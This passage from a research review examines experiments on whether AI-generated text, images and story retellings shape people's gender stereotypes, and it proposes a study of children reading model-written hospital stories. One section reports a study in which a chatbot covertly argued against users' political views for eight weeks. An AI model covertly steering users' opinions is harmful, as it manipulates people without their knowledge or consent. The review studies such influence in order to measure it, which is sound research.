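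In the studies by Menz and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, the models usually wrote more female doctors than male ones. If word suggestions had the same tendency, they would work like the counter-stereotypical suggestions for doctors and like the stereotypical ones for nurses. Writers might then produce more female doctors but still almost no male nurses.

Baumler and Daumé did not test whether the suggestions changed anyone's beliefs. They asked about gender stereotypes after the writing tasks, but only to learn what views people already held. They first gave everyone a one-minute break with a video of kittens, to keep the suggestions from affecting the answers. They also say it is less clear whether changes in assisted writing affect the people who read it.

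### Descriptions of strangers

In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) gave people text that was closer to a story, because it described someone's character. Participants looked at photographs of 24 strangers and chose the traits that best fitted their first impression of each. They then did the same for 24 new faces, with advice they believed came from an AI analysing the photographs.

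The four experiments had 782 participants in total. In the first two, the advice was only a pair of highlighted traits. In the other two, which had 388 participants, it was a description of about 30 words written by GPT-3.5. The researchers didn't show the model the faces. They gave it three traits for each description and told it not to use gendered pronouns, so they could attach any description to any photograph.

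Allan and colleagues measured bias using other people's earlier ratings of how strongly each trait was associated with women or men. The bias was the difference between the average rating of the traits participants chose for men and the average for those they chose for women. Participants were biased before they received any advice. Stereotypical descriptions increased the bias, and counter-stereotypical ones reversed it, so that the traits chosen for women were more typically male than those chosen for men. Neutral descriptions removed the bias in the third experiment but not in the fourth, in which GPT-3.5 no longer had to use the exact trait words.

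Allan and colleagues also report that stereotypical advice spreads more effectively than counter-stereotypical advice. They divided the bias in people's choices by the bias in the advice and got 46% for stereotypical advice and 29% for counter-stereotypical advice in the second experiment. But this measure includes people's initial bias. If that bias equalled 8.5% of the bias in the advice, and either kind of advice moved the measure by 37.5 percentage points, the results would be 46% and 29% even though both kinds were equally influential. With GPT-3.5's descriptions in the third experiment, the figures were 51% and 45%, and the difference was not significant.

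How often people followed the advice is better evidence of resistance. They followed counter-stereotypical advice less often than stereotypical advice for men's faces, but about equally often for women's faces. People seem more willing to see a woman as typically masculine than a man as typically feminine, which may also be relevant to stories about male nurses.

The description stayed on the screen while people made their choices, so they could have picked words directly from it. In the third experiment, it usually contained at least two of the three traits that the researchers had given GPT-3.5. The fourth experiment reduces this concern, because descriptions based on male traits contained only about one of the three words on average, and the stereotypical advice still increased the bias. But there was no final round of faces without advice, so we can't tell whether the advice would have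 affected how people judged new faces on their own.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* suggests how AI could learn a bias from people and then strengthen it in them. People judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad on average, and their answers were slightly biased. An AI trained on those answers had a larger bias, and new participants who saw its answers became more biased themselves. This didn't happen when people interacted only with other people. The faces involved no story or social stereotype, so this is indirect evidence about fiction.

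### Pictures of people at work

Pictures resemble stories less than these texts do, but the experiments with pictures did test people's associations and beliefs afterwards.

*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 1,881 Americans. Most participants tried what appeared to be a new image generator. They selected prompts such as "physicist" and "nurse" and saw four pictures for each of 12 jobs. The researchers had made the pictures in advance with Stable Diffusion XL and controlled how many showed women and men.

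Participants then took an Implicit Association Test, the kind of sorting task that Lai and colleagues used to measure racial preferences. Higher scores on this version mean that a person associates brilliance, through words such as "genius", more strongly with men than with women.

| What people saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No pictures | – | 0.18 | – |
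| All stereotypical | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three in four stereotypical | 0.15 | – | – |
| Half women, half men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All counter-stereotypical | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotypical pictures did not increase the bias. The group that saw three stereotypical pictures out of four is especially useful because its pictures were closer to ordinary AI output than the text in any of the other experiments. When Sim and colleagues gave the image generator plain prompts, 79% to 96% of the pictures of each job showed the stereotypical gender.

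The benefit of counter-stereotypical pictures is less certain than the study's abstract suggests. In Study 1, people who saw them had significantly lower scores than people who saw only objects. In Study 2, the difference was barely significant, and only when compared with people who saw no pictures. In Study 3, it disappeared. The simple average of the three comparisons with the objects-only groups is a reduction of about 0.04, with a similar margin of error. People's stated beliefs about gender and brilliance did not change significantly in either of the studies that measured them.

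When Sim and colleagues asked the participants in Study 3 what an image generator should show, 44% chose the real proportions of women and men in each job, and 32% chose equal numbers. Only 4% chose pictures that reverse the usual pattern.

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) did find that skewed pictures increased bias. In one version of the experiment, people saw the faces of six accountants, mathematical scientists or tailors, then estimated what percentage of Americans in that profession are men. Compared with people who saw no pictures, those who saw six men gave higher estimates and those who saw three men and three women gave lower ones.

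The researchers ran the same kind of test on the share of white people in three professions, the share of Middle Eastern men with beards and the share of Middle Eastern women who wear head coverings. Varied pictures lowered the estimates on all four questions. Uniform pictures raised them on every question except the one about white people. Telling participants that the pictures came from an AI rather than an artist made no significant difference.

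Several differences between the two sets of studies might explain the conflicting results. AlDahoul and colleagues asked people about what the pictures showed, immediately after they saw them. Sim and colleagues showed people material about jobs but tested how quickly they connected men with brilliance. A picture of a male architect might change someone's guess about architects without affecting that connection.

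The pictures also differed in their gender balance. Sim and colleagues used six typically male jobs and six typically female ones, so even the fully stereotypical set contained as many women as men. In the other experiment, people saw six men in a row. They also had to record each person's apparent gender, which drew attention to the pattern and may have hinted at the answer the researchers expected. Nobody has tested these explanations, but an easy first step would be to give the same participants both an estimation task and a reaction-time test.

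For stories about jobs, an estimate is probably a more relevant measure than a sorting task. A child who has met only female nurses in books may guess that nearly all nurses are women, however the child does on a sorting task. But AlDahoul and colleagues treat a lower estimate as less biased regardless of the true percentage, so varied pictures could reduce "bias" on their measure while making people less accurate. People can also spot a pattern in six pictures at a glance, whereas they usually meet the nurses in stories one at a time, days apart.

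### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these experiments, people saw the AI's output in a single session. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested more gradual influence on 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

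Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This result counts against the idea that exposure to a biased AI must add up to a large effect over time, but participants may have had little exposure to the bias. Someone who uses a chatbot mostly for recipes and emails could go eight weeks while hardly discussing economic policy. Readers of a story about a nurse, by contrast, usually learn the nurse's gender in the first paragraph.

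The result is also hard to apply to stories because politics differs from stereotypes. The chatbot argued against views people already held, and they might have had reasons ready to defend them. Most readers find nothing to resist in a story about a female nurse, but they also have little to change their minds about. Young children might respond differently, since many have only begun to form beliefs about jobs.

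An open conversation also differs from a story because a chatbot can respond to each objection. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared conversations with fixed messages written by AI. The conversations were 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. The reported differences imply that the fixed messages moved opinion by about 7 percentage points. As with a story, the reader can't reply to a fixed message, but these messages were openly persuasive.

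A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. The effect of the rescue story in Lai and colleagues' experiments had nearly vanished within days, so AI-written arguments can have longer-lasting effects than that story did. Whether a character's gender or role in an AI-written story can also have lasting effects is unknown.

The only hint about how long-term exposure affects stereotypes is a correlation. In Sim and colleagues' first two studies, people who used image generators more often also expressed more sexist views. The correlations in the second study were between about 0.13 and 0.21. The pictures might have influenced these people, but people with sexist views might also be more likely to use image generators.

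### When a model retells a story

A model can also alter a story that someone else wrote. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had ChatGPT shorten a story, then shorten its own summary, and so on for three rounds, much like the telephone game. They repeated the process five times.

In the story about gender, a husband hoping for a promotion invites his boss to a dinner party, and his wife cooks. She also goes out for drinks with friends beforehand, which the researchers counted as inconsistent with the stereotype. ChatGPT kept about 6 percentage points more of the stereotypical information than of the rest, the smallest preference the researchers found. In other stories, it strongly favoured gossip and possible threats over neutral details.

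In the original experiment with human participants, the early retellings kept more of the details that contradicted the stereotype, perhaps because surprising details are easier to remember. The participants favored stereotypical details only later in the chain, whereas ChatGPT favored them from its first summary.

This suggests a possible problem for a teacher who asks a model to shorten a story about an unconventional character, since the model may cut the details that make her unconventional. But the finding about gender comes from one story and a January 2023 version of ChatGPT, so it is mainly of historical interest. Acerbi and Stubbersfield also had no human readers, so they could not show that the output changed anyone's beliefs.

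### The missing experiment

A limited search found no experiment in which people read ordinary, unaltered stories by a language model and then took a test of their stereotypes. Suitable stories already exist. Muthukumarana and colleagues, for example, had people rate some of their bedtime stories but did not test whether the stories changed readers' views of girls and boys.

Such an experiment could use stories set in hospitals. The researchers would ask a current model for several hundred of them, without mentioning gender, and keep whatever it wrote. They would then randomly assign families to receive one of four collections, with ten stories in each:

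- **Unaltered stories**, drawn at random from the model's output.
- **Balanced stories**, which keep the same plots but reassign genders so that half of the nurses and half of the surgeons are men.
- **Human-written stories** about hospitals.
- **Unrelated stories** with no jobs in them.

Comparing the unaltered stories with the balanced ones would isolate the effect of who has which role. Comparing the unaltered stories with the human-written ones would show whether the model's stories do more harm than the books they might replace. The unrelated stories would show whether reading about hospitals changes beliefs at all. Families in the same group should receive different stories so that one memorable character could not produce the whole result.

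The researchers would question the children before the reading, soon after it and several months later. They could ask how many nurses out of ten are men, whether a boy could be a good nurse and which jobs the child would like. The children could also make up a story about a nurse, which would test whether their own stories showed the same skew.

The experiment would have to be much larger than Hossain and colleagues' study. Researchers need about 15.7/*d*² people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between them. The table applies this formula to effects from earlier research.

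| Size of the effect | Where it comes from | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | Films, television, radio and podcasts, all experiments | 270 |
| 0.11 | The same media, field experiments only | 1,300 |
| 0.034 | Eight weeks of covert political argument | 13,600 |

The first two effects come mostly from comparing a story with no story or an unrelated one. The difference between two versions of the same story would probably be smaller, so even 1,300 families per group might not be enough to detect it. If the children's earlier answers had a correlation of 0.7 with their later ones, adjusting for the earlier answers would cut the number of families needed by about half.

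The unaltered collection would contain only stories that any parent can already get from a chatbot, which may ease ethical concerns about randomly assigning children to stereotyped stories. The researchers could also give every family the balanced collection after the study.
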